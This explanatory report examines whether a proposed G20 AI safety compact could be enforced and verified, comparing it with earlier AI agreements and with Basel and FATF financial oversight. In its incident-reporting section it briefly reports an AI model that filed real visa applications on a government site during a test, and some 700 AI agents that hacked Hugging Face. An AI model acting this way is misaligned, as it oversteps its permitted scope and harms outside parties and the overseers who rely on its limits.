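# Can a G20 agreement enforce AI safety measures, and how would states verify compliance?

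## What is being proposed, and what would enforcing it mean?

The Manchester Compact is an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) safety that Britain wants the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of the world's largest economies, to adopt at its leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027. As of early December 2026, Britain had published no text for it. It would mainly cover frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time, and the few companies that build them. The G20 cannot legally bind its members, which raises the questions of whether such an agreement could make a state do anything it would not have done anyway, and how other states would find out if it did not comply.

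Andy Burnham, British prime minister since July 2026, announced the plan in his first speech to the UN General Assembly, on 22 September. According to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*, he would put AI "at the heart" of Britain's G20 presidency and work towards "a single set of global principles and standards". His model was the small working groups the G20 formed during the 2008 financial crisis, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The Associated Press, in Mint's *British PM says warnings about AI must be heeded*, pointed out that he must persuade other countries to adopt rules on transparency and on access to AI models, and then, harder still, get the technology companies to sign on.

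Burnham named the plan and gave some of its content on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He wants leaders to agree the compact at the Manchester summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27–28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails". First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open with governments and the public about known risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. Fourth, the public should have grounds for confidence that AI is a force for good, used in science and medicine and kept out of the hands of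 bad actors.

These promises differ in kind. Reporting an incident is an act that happens on a particular date, and an independent expert is either let into the building or not. Human control is a property of the systems themselves, so a government can promise only to pursue it. The public-benefit guardrail is even vaguer, and press reports disagreed about what it was. IBTimes UK described it as benefit to the public, while the Associated Press, in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, described it as keeping the technology from bad actors. Anyone checking compliance, which means behaviour that matches what a state agreed to do, would do best to start with reporting and independent access.

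Burnham based his case on a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes from the letter. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and AISI wrote that the prospect of "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". Its central judgement, though it remained "highly uncertain", was that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It was blunter about present safety techniques, which it said have "significant limitations", and it knew of no dependable evidence that they would be enough for much stronger models.

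The forecast is an expert judgement about a trend, and AISI openly stated its doubts about it. The remark about techniques describes the current evidence. It means that nobody can yet show the techniques will work, not that they will fail. AISI belongs to the government that is promoting the compact, and Burnham himself asked it to publish the letter, so this is hardly a disinterested outside opinion. But if AISI had only wanted to give the prime minister a slogan, it would have had little reason to write "highly uncertain" into the main finding.

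Technical standards are supposed to turn the guardrails into something a company could follow. Burnham's office promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December 2026. AISI had described its own aims more modestly. In a post of 12 October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026), it spoke of helping to establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". In an interview on 3 December for Asianet Newsable's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still describing the standards as work that Britain would do with India and other countries. The route to a rule therefore has several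 steps, each of them optional. Best practice may become a standard, leaders may endorse the standard, and governments may then write it into law.

It is also unclear what form the compact would take. Few people knew, according to Politico's reporting, as summarised in Greek in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Politico expected Burnham to avoid any substantive move in Miami, where he formally takes over the G20 presidency from Donald Trump, and to begin private talks instead. One senior figure spoke of an approach almost like a "coalition of the willing", which would differ from an agreement of the whole G20.

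### What the G20 can adopt

The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, and its leaders have met since 2008. Its members are Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and the African Union. It has no charter, no permanent secretariat, no court and no inspectors. The presidency passes to a different country each year, and that country sets the agenda, supplies the staff and hosts the summit. The available technical expertise is in national bodies such as AISI. According to Associated Press figures, AISI's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which has roughly $10 million. Burnham has offered AISI's help to other countries.

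Members adopt texts by consensus, without a vote, so in principle any of them can block one. In practice, the meaning of consensus is unsettled because no charter defines it. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* recounts that the American delegation stayed away from the Johannesburg summit of November 2025 and declined to join the leaders' declaration, which the other members adopted anyway. Days later, Trump announced that he would not invite South Africa, a founding member, to the next summit, and the other members had no rule to cite against him. Trump has also dismissed the need for AI guardrails. Britain could still go ahead in Manchester without the United States, as the others did in Johannesburg, but the compact would then leave out the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their models.

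The need for every member to agree also affects the wording. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) reports that 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 never use the language of race and rivalry in their passages on AI governance. Turobov takes this as a sign of a cooperative norm that held through a pandemic and a war. The absence of such language could equally be explained by drafters leaving out whatever any one member would strike.

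A G20 summit normally produces a declaration, which the members adopt by consensus and which carries political weight but no legal force. People often call it a resolution, which invites confusion with United Nations resolutions. Lawyers call non-binding standards of this kind soft law. States may still follow them, copy them into national law or be judged against them. The Carolina Principles, a light-touch set of principles on emerging technology that G20 ministers endorsed in September 2026, are soft law.

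A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law, but only on the states that join it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, the parties to a treaty in force must perform it in good faith. States commonly sign first and ratify later, after getting any approval their constitutions require, which in the United States means two thirds of the senators present. A treaty's title matters little, since the test is whether the parties meant to create legal obligations. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held, in a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, that the signed minutes of a meeting of foreign ministers were a binding agreement. Calling a G20 text a "compact" therefore doesn't determine whether it is binding, though the G20's habits all point to a text without legal force.

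A UN Security Council resolution can bind states that never agreed to it. Article 25 of the UN Charter requires all members to carry out the Council's decisions, and where the Council finds a threat to peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force. It has also used this power to make general rules. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups, regardless of which treaties the state has signed. A similar resolution on AI is conceivable, but it would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States, all of which are also G20 members. If the United States or China rejected AI rules in the G20, it could therefore block them in the Council too.

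### Three questions in one word

Enforcement, in the strict sense, means measures that penalize non-compliance or make it impossible. People who ask whether a G20 agreement could "enforce" AI safety usually use the word more broadly, to ask whether the commitment would be legally binding, whether anyone could detect a breach, and whether a breach would have consequences. Detecting a breach requires verification, which means gathering and assessing evidence of whether another party is complying.

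An agreement without legal force could in principle have stronger verification than some treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a binding treaty with no inspectorate. The Stockholm Document of 1986 was only a political commitment, yet it gave each of its 35 states, from both sides of the Cold War, a right to inspect military activities on the territory of the others.

Suppose the G20 adopts one promise from Burnham's list, that developers report serious incidents. Governments make the promise, but companies have the facts, so each government must first turn it into a duty for its own developers. In October 2026, the United States was demanding that developers disclose incidents but did not yet have a procedure for it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed that month. During a test, one of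 its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there across May and August. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and days later it put an official in charge of designing a process for doing so. The day after that, three federal agencies published voluntary incident practices.

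Even a binding duty applies only to what its definitions cover. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI had created hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to California officials, the incident did not meet the threshold of the state's mandatory reporting law. If the G20 promise had existed and used California's threshold, saying nothing about one of the best-known AI incidents of the year would have fully complied with it. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has suggested that interested countries begin a voluntary reporting pilot by agreeing on common categories of incident and on what information to share, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. Unless they agree on these, two governments could look at the same event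 and disagree about whether anyone had broken a promise.

A missing report does not prove a breach, because a developer with no incidents and a developer hiding one both submit nothing. Evidence of a breach has to come from elsewhere. In the recent cases GovAI describes, the public learned of incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that rogue agents had broken into, and the AI firms' own disclosures. The visa applications came to light because Anthropic chose to report them. Nobody knows how many incidents had no outside victim and were not disclosed by the developer, and counting the reports received will not reveal the number.

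The consequences depend on who has failed. If a company fails to report, its own government can fine it if the law allows. If the company does report, there may still be no further action. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent external investigation. If a government fails to pass a reporting law, or passes one and doesn't enforce it, the G20 has no body to rule on the failure and no penalty to apply, so any consequence would have to come from other governments. For this promise, detecting unreported incidents may be a harder problem than the G20 text's lack of legal force, since national law can require reporting, and in California and the EU it partly does.

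### Chips and computing

Computing hardware is easier to observe than an incident inside a company, so many schemes for checking AI agreements start with it. An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running large AI models, and companies install thousands of them in data centres. Compute is the work these chips do, or loosely the chips themselves, and it is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model. Lawmakers can attach rules to the size of a run by setting a compute threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do at most about 10^15 FLOP a second, and perhaps 40% of that in real training, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 30,000 of them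 for a little over three months. Running a finished model to get outputs is called inference. Each answer takes very little compute by comparison, but millions of users can make the total enormous. Largely the same chips are used for training and inference, so an inspector who has counted the chips in a data centre still does not know which they are being used for.

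## What have governments agreed on AI so far?

Whoever drafts the Manchester Compact will start from texts that governments have already signed. The G20's members have been adopting language on AI since 2019, and most have signed other texts at the Council of Europe, AI summits or the United Nations. The value of each text to another government depends on who agreed to it, what they promised, whether the promise binds them, and whether anyone checks that they keep it.

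### The G20's own texts

Trade and digital ministers adopted the G20 AI Principles at Tsukuba, Japan, in June 2019. They drew them from a recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. The five principles cover inclusive growth and sustainable development; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. In their G20 statement, the ministers said that the principles would guide them but "are non-binding".

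Even a binding version would have been hard to break, because "robustness, security and safety", like human control in Burnham's list, are qualities of systems rather than actions with a deadline. The ministers also didn't set up any review. They agreed to share information through an online repository of members' digital policies, which can give governments ideas but doesn't show whether anyone follows the principles. The closest thing to a check comes from the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which grades members each year on a selection of their summit promises but has no more access to governments than other academics do.

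Later G20 presidencies repeated the principles and added new topics, with Italy adding labour rights in 2021 and Brazil adding the problem of biased hiring algorithms in 2024. Turobov notes that the documents leave the concentration of ownership and market power in AI largely unexamined. That gap matters because an AI safety agreement would mainly concern a handful of companies.

In Johannesburg in November 2025, G20 leaders reaffirmed the 2019 principles. Four paragraphs of their declaration deal with AI. In the strongest sentence, they listed issues that "must be addressed" for AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy, including regulation, safety, human oversight, transparency and privacy, but did not say by whom. They also promised to promote international cooperation and "further discussions", recognised the role of the UN, and welcomed a voluntary initiative to help African countries get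 computing power and train specialists.

The same leaders chose to include checks on other policies in a declaration. On food security, they undertook to "review progress on implementation" of an agreed set of policies. On crypto assets, they welcomed a peer review by the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks in the world's financial system. The AI paragraphs contain no similar check.

Argentina and the absent United States refused to endorse the declaration, but South Africa persuaded all the other members to do so, according to Reuters' *G20 declaration in defiance of US marks rare victory for multilateralism* (2025). South African officials said that Washington had pressed them not to adopt anything in its absence, according to Sasipornkarn's *G20 adopts declaration despite US boycott* (2025). The leaders adopted the text at the start of the summit, which is unusual. South Africa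 justified the adoption by citing "sufficient consensus", a term that Gu's *What the G20 Summit Declaration Means* (2025) attributes to the hosts.

The traditional rule counts objections only from members in attendance, but Argentina attended and objected. Its Foreign Ministry complained in *The Argentine Republic did not join the final document* (2025) about a breach of the consensus rule and about the passage on the Middle East, but did not mention AI. The episode is therefore poor evidence of disagreement about AI, though it does affect which commitments each state can be held to. The United States can fairly say that it never accepted the AI paragraphs of 2025, but it did join the 2019 principles during Trump's first term.

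The Carolina Principles have the wider support. Ministers from all G20 members endorsed them at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September 2026, and Business Standard noted that these included China and Russia. The official text, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), covers emerging technologies in general and does not contain the words "artificial intelligence" or "safety". Most of it concerns research funding, trials of new products and public procurement. The part on regulation comes last, under the heading of enabling adoption.

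Press reports differ on how far that part goes. Business Standard reported that the principles call on members to "avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance". The official text has no such clause. What the ministers "aim to" do is the following:

- "Apply existing sector-specific regulatory frameworks to emerging technologies, where appropriate".
- "Focus any new regulation on novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address", and write new rules to fill gaps.
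- Provide clarity by "relying on existing legal frameworks where possible", while giving regulators flexibility where those frameworks fit badly.

A member could set up an AI regulator consistently with the ministers' text if it could point to a gap in its existing law. MeriTalk kept closer to the wording and reported a preference for existing rules over new requirements. The stronger version may have come from the American negotiating position. The day before the ministers endorsed the text, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported a White House official as saying that Washington would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. The endorsed text contains no such restriction.

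Much of what they wrote would not help an inspector. They called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing for international discussions, and to consider what would be lost by delaying a technology when they regulate it. They describe international cooperation as "voluntary". Britain's best opportunity is their support for "performance-based and outcome-oriented standards", including international ones, because AISI proposes to supply technical standards.

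The ministers issued a longer statement alongside the principles, in which the G20 members aim to build "our own sovereign policy frameworks informed by" them. They also "acknowledge" the AI Principles of 2019, which the leaders in Johannesburg had "reaffirmed". Diplomats choose such verbs with care, and to acknowledge a text is to admit that it exists. (The statement also mentions an "AI Prosperity Compact", a voluntary scheme for training workers, which has nothing to do with Manchester.)

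By early December 2026, ministers had endorsed the Carolina Principles but leaders had not. The leaders were due to adopt them formally at the Miami summit on 14 and 15 December (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). The main obstacle was trade rather than AI. Members were quarrelling over an American attempt to revise world trade rules and had set aside 11 and 12 December for a last round of talks on the declaration, according to a Russian news report (Осколкова, *США хотят узаконить тарифные войны Трампа на саммите G20*, 2026).

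### The treaty

The only treaty in this collection is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law and opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Britain, the United States and the European Union signed the treaty that day, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. States outside Europe can join, but China and India did not help negotiate it.

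Parties to the convention must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks and impacts of AI systems and give people a remedy when a system violates their rights. For other private companies, each party can either apply the convention's obligations directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". Most of what a frontier developer does falls under this looser rule.

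The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, though those activities must still respect international law. Research and development on systems not yet in use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exemption matters little for ordinary uses of AI, such as a benefits office that scores claimants by algorithm, but it could greatly weaken the convention for frontier models, because the self-improvement that AISI warned Burnham about would arise inside a company before it released anything.

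The convention enters into force three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. At the end of 2025, more than a year after the signing ceremony in Vilnius, it was still not in force. The Council's treaty office publishes the list of ratifications as they arrive.

Once the convention is in force, each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. Each must also have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The conference can discuss the reports and make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and no penalties. Parties that disagree about what the text means must settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention would therefore legally bind governments, but they would supply most of the evidence about their own compliance.

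### The AI summits

In November 2023, Britain began a separate series of summits at Bletchley Park that came closer to the subject of the Manchester Compact. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together and to keep meeting. The declaration has no legal force and does not require anyone to test models. A smaller group of governments, without China, went further in a separate statement and agreed with leading companies that governments should take part in testing models before release.

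At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made the most specific promises of the series. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, naming the thresholds at which severe risks from its models would become intolerable and explaining how it would stay below them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

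That promise is far stronger than anything in the G20 texts. But the company chooses the threshold, decides how to measure its model against it, and judges whether its own precautions are good enough. It can also revise the framework if its model gets close to the threshold. The promise is voluntary, and no government agreed to verify it.

After Seoul, the summits moved away from safety. In Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused. Britain, which is now asking other countries to sign an agreement, complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 focused on spreading the benefits of AI, and more than eighty countries, including the United States and China,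 endorsed its declaration. Like the earlier texts, it was voluntary. As the summits' texts became broader, more governments could accept them, but they contained less that anyone could check.

### The United Nations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies by consensus, both limited to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts who serve in a personal capacity. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties, with the first planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

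By February 2026 the consensus had ended. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, and the United States, home to the most advanced AI companies, voted against. The appointment stood because the Assembly needs only a majority.

Neither body asks states to promise anything about their own AI, so there is little for states to comply with. The panel's task is to assess existing research and write summaries that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It has no power to demand unpublished test results from a company or to enter a laboratory. It could still help an agreement like Burnham's, since governments that dispute whether a danger is real are unlikely to agree on a rule against it.

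### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have also addressed the issue bilaterally. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their published accounts. This was a political statement with no procedure for checking compliance. Adding one would be difficult because neither country lets the other examine its nuclear command systems.

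In September 2026, the United States and China reached understandings about holding talks on AI. After Trump met Xi, the American side announced on 25 September that the two countries would open a channel for AI incidents and begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In its statement a day later, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The United States said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", while China said only that it valued the American use of it.

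When two governments announce an understanding in separate statements, only the points that appear in both can safely be treated as agreed. Here, the only shared point is a dialogue on AI. What officials on one side later tell reporters about the dialogue's purpose is evidence of what that side wants, but the other side has not agreed to it. A channel for incidents is useful only if someone decides to use it.

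### An accord between a government and companies

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is not an agreement between states. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

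On paper, the accord comes closer to verification than the G20 has, because it endorses external audits. Critics object that it describes what its signatories "believe" and what companies "should" do, which creates no duty that anyone could test. A company that declares it believes independent auditors should examine its safety controls keeps its word as long as it still believes this, even if no auditor ever arrives. If it had instead written that it *will* admit a specified kind of auditor by 1 March and publish the findings, anyone could check on 2 March whether it had done so.

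The criticism of the wording is right, but the accord could still have an effect. A company that has publicly endorsed external audits will be embarrassed to refuse one, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement. But the pressure would come from an American president, who is free to relax it. No other government is a party to the accord, so Britain or China could not complain of a breach even if the wording were firm enough to be breached.

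### Whether earlier promises were kept

Companies have a mixed record of keeping voluntary commitments on AI. The most systematic evidence concerns the commitments that the Biden administration obtained from sixteen companies in 2023 and 2024, which covered matters such as outside testing, cybersecurity and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The average was 17% for securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and eleven companies scored zero.

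A company that scored zero on securing its model weights may still protect them well and keep quiet about it, since disclosing security measures can help thieves. The researchers measured whether an outsider could tell, and for most companies an outsider could not. This commitment is perhaps the one that matters most to other governments.

The Seoul commitments are easier to judge in one respect, because anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework. About twenty companies had signed when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed these frameworks in 2025 and counted twelve companies that had published one. xAI released a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but it missed that deadline and published the framework in August 2025. Most signatories therefore published a framework, some of them late, and those that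 fell behind faced no penalty beyond bad press.

Signatories and critics can also disagree about whether a promise was broken. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its safety information about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of violating its Seoul commitments, Time magazine reported. Google said it was honouring them. The commitments call for transparency but set no deadline tied to a model's release, and they name nobody to decide such disagreements, so the dispute went unresolved.

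Testing before release came more slowly. In April 2024, five months after Bletchley, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading company to have given the British institute any access to models before release. By the end of that year, the institute and its American counterpart had tested new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before their launch. The companies allowed this without any legal compulsion, which is a point in favour of voluntary agreements, but they also chose when to grant access and remained free to withdraw it.

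| Agreement | Who agreed | What they promised | Does it bind? | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 AI Principles, 2019 | All G20 members at the time | To be guided by five broad principles | No | No official review |
| Johannesburg declaration, 2025 | G20 members except the United States and Argentina | To reaffirm the 2019 principles and promote cooperation | No | No review of the AI paragraphs |
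| Carolina Principles, September 2026 | Ministers of all G20 members; leaders had yet to meet in early December | To prefer existing rules and aim new ones at gaps | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signatories include Britain, the United States, the EU, Canada and Japan | To keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with wide exemptions | Yes, on states that ratify, once in force; not in force at the end of 2025 | Parties report on themselves; national oversight bodies; no international inspectors |
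| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | To study frontier risks together | No | No |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first, about 20 later | To publish safety frameworks and stop if risks exceed their own thresholds | No | Outside researchers, from published documents |
| Paris and New Delhi summit texts, 2025 and 2026 | About 60 countries, without the United States and Britain; then more than 80, with the United States | To widen access to AI and its benefits | No | No |
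| UN panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | General Assembly, by consensus; the United States later voted against the panel's members | To assess research and hold yearly talks | Creates no duties concerning states' own AI | The panel reviews research, not compliance |
| US–China understanding, September 2026 | The United States and China, in separate statements | To hold a dialogue; the American side also announced an incident channel | No | No |
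| White House Accord, September 2026 | Trump and six companies | Support for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | No | An auditor is envisaged, but there is no enforceable duty to admit one |

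## How can a non-binding G20 agreement change what states do?

Some of the G20's promises on finance have changed the law in dozens of countries through other organisations, even though they, like its promises on AI, have no legal force. allAfrica's *On Paper, It Was Africa's G20* quotes a diplomat who called the G20 a "ginger group", meaning that it exists to prod other bodies into making decisions.

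In finance, leaders set an aim, such as making banks better able to absorb losses. A specialist body then wrote a standard precise enough to test. Governments put the standard into national law, which bound the banks on their territory. Officials from other countries reviewed that law and published their findings. Banks and investors could then become wary of a country that lagged.

Burnham wants to repeat this with AI. In his UN speech, ABC Color reported, he said the working groups of 2008 "worked" because they settled principles for each country to apply. According to Enikos's summary of Politico's reporting, some in the British government expect two stages. The first would be standards that AI companies could largely police themselves. The second would be a formal global agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist.

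### Bank capital

G20 leaders held their first summit in Washington in November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and agreed an action plan with 47 items. At their London summit the following April, they published a progress report on all 47, according to the G20's *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009). Nothing the G20 has adopted on AI has had similar follow-up.

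In London the leaders also turned the Financial Stability Forum, a small group of regulators founded in 1999, into the Financial Stability Board, with more members and what the G20's *London Summit* (2009) called "a strengthened mandate". The Financial Stability Board (2009) announced the next day that it would help national authorities and standard-setters find weaknesses in the financial system and agree on rules to fix them. The board's charter creates no legal obligations, but members commit to letting the others review them.

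The detailed rules on bank capital came from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors founded in 1974. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors and other creditors lose anything. Under the committee's Basel III standards, which G20 leaders endorsed in Seoul in 2010, the minimum for the highest-quality capital rose from 2% to 4.5% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, plus a buffer of 2.5%. A supervisor can calculate whether a bank meets such a requirement, but nobody can yet calculate whether an AI system is under "human control".

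The Basel Committee cannot make a country adopt its standards, so it compares each member's banking regulations with the agreed minimum and publishes a separate report on each jurisdiction. In 2014 it judged the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant". According to GlobalCapital's *Regulator Says EU Messed Up Capital Rules*, this meant that European banks might hold too little capital against a future crisis. No penalty followed, and the EU still exempts banks' derivative trades with many non-financial companies from one of the capital charges.

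Most criticism had more effect than that. The reviews had identified 98 flaws in national rules. The Risk.net article *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment* reported that authorities had dealt with most of them, though some were "dragging their feet". Publicity seems to be enough when a flaw is easy to fix, but it is much less effective against an exemption that a large member wants to keep.

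The reviews also track delay. Most members had the first Basel III capital rules in force within about four years, while the crisis was still fresh. The final part, agreed between 2017 and 2019, was due in January 2023. *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* (2025) reported that only about a third of jurisdictions had implemented all of it by September 2025, with Turkey and India furthest behind. A few days later, the Basel Committee (2025) reported that the main standards on credit and operational risk were in effect in around 80% of members. The first figure is lower because it counts only countries that had finished everything. At the end of September 2026, almost four years after the deadline, three quarters of members had published rules covering all the standards due in 2023, according to the Basel Committee (2026). By contrast, Burnham told MPs that November 2027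 "would be too late" to agree AI safeguards, as Enikos reported.

The Basel reviews show that rival powers will let foreign officials grade their regulations. The United States, China and the EU all submit their banking rules for review, and reports on how each applies one of the standards, a cap on borrowing, should appear in the second quarter of 2027, according to the Basel Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions*. But the reviewers mainly read rules. They do not go into Chinese or American banks to inspect their loans, and checking a frontier AI developer would require something closer to that kind of inspection.

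### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has gone further than the Basel Committee, because its reviews can put a country on a public list of high-risk jurisdictions, which governments fear. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, created it in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money, and its work later expanded to the financing of terrorism. Its 40 Recommendations are not a treaty. The FATF has about 40 members, and most other countries have agreed through regional bodies to follow its standards, although they had little part in writing them. In September 2009, G20 leaders in Pittsburgh asked the FATF to publish a list of high-risk jurisdictions by the following February, and it met that deadline.

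The process for putting a country on that list starts with a mutual evaluation, which happens about once a decade. Experts from other countries and organisations first compare the country's laws with the Recommendations and grade it on each one, from compliant to non-compliant. They then visit to judge whether the system works in practice. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) reports that evaluators give more weight to practice than before in the current round, which began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years. FATF members discuss the draft report before publishing it.

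A country with enough failing grades becomes eligible for listing and has time to improve. If it does too little, the FATF can put it on the grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", and publish a plan of what it must fix. Nineteen countries were on the grey list in February 2021. The blacklist is for countries that do not cooperate. For Iran and North Korea, the FATF asks its members to take countermeasures, which can mean cutting off business altogether. It added Myanmar to the blacklist in 2022 but asked only for closer checks on transactions.

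Grey-listing carries no formal restriction, and any penalty comes from banks. The political scientist Julia Morse, in a talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, explained why banks respond to the list. Regulators require banks to find out who their customers are and to check the risky ones more closely. A bank that fails to do so can be fined heavily, and Standard Chartered was fined $1.1 billion for money-laundering and sanctions failures. But the rules don't specify exactly which customers are risky, and the FATF's list is a simple measure that a bank can use in its risk models. Customers in a listed country then face delays and higher costs, and some foreign banks stop serving them.

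Being listed by the FATF changes the politics inside a country. Banks normally lobby against regulation, but Morse found that banking associations in listed countries often press their governments for stricter laws to get the country off the list. In the Philippines, grey-listing had little visible effect at first. Lending by foreign banks then fell sharply as the country stayed on the list and the FATF threatened to move it to a worse category. Companies that handle money sent home by Filipinos abroad were among the strongest advocates of a new law.

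Morse's broader evidence is how quickly such laws spread. About 20 countries had strong laws against financing terrorism in 2009, and more than 100 had them six years later. The UN Security Council had already passed a legally binding resolution in 2001, after the September 11 attacks, ordering every state to make terrorist financing a crime, but many of the laws that followed had large gaps. The rapid improvement came after 2010, when the FATF began publishing its list. American pressure and imitation may explain part of it, but the case shows that legally binding measures are not always more effective than non-binding ones.

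The best-known estimate of the damage grey-listing does is by Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. They studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017, and estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP when a country was grey-listed. This is about 1.9% of annual GDP for each quarter that the effect lasts. Countries with weak controls often have other problems that put investors off, so they used a statistical method to select which other influences on capital flows to allow for from a long list. In their simpler before-and-after comparison, inflows recovered quickly after the initial drop.

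Other estimates are lower. Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, found that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Part of the difference arises because they tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from what banks had already done during the evaluation. They also found that countries recovered only 40 to 70% of the loss after leaving the list. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, doubted that markets enforce the lists at all. Banks have many other lists to consult, and they can buy risk profiles of individual customers that are far more detailed than a country's grey or black listing.

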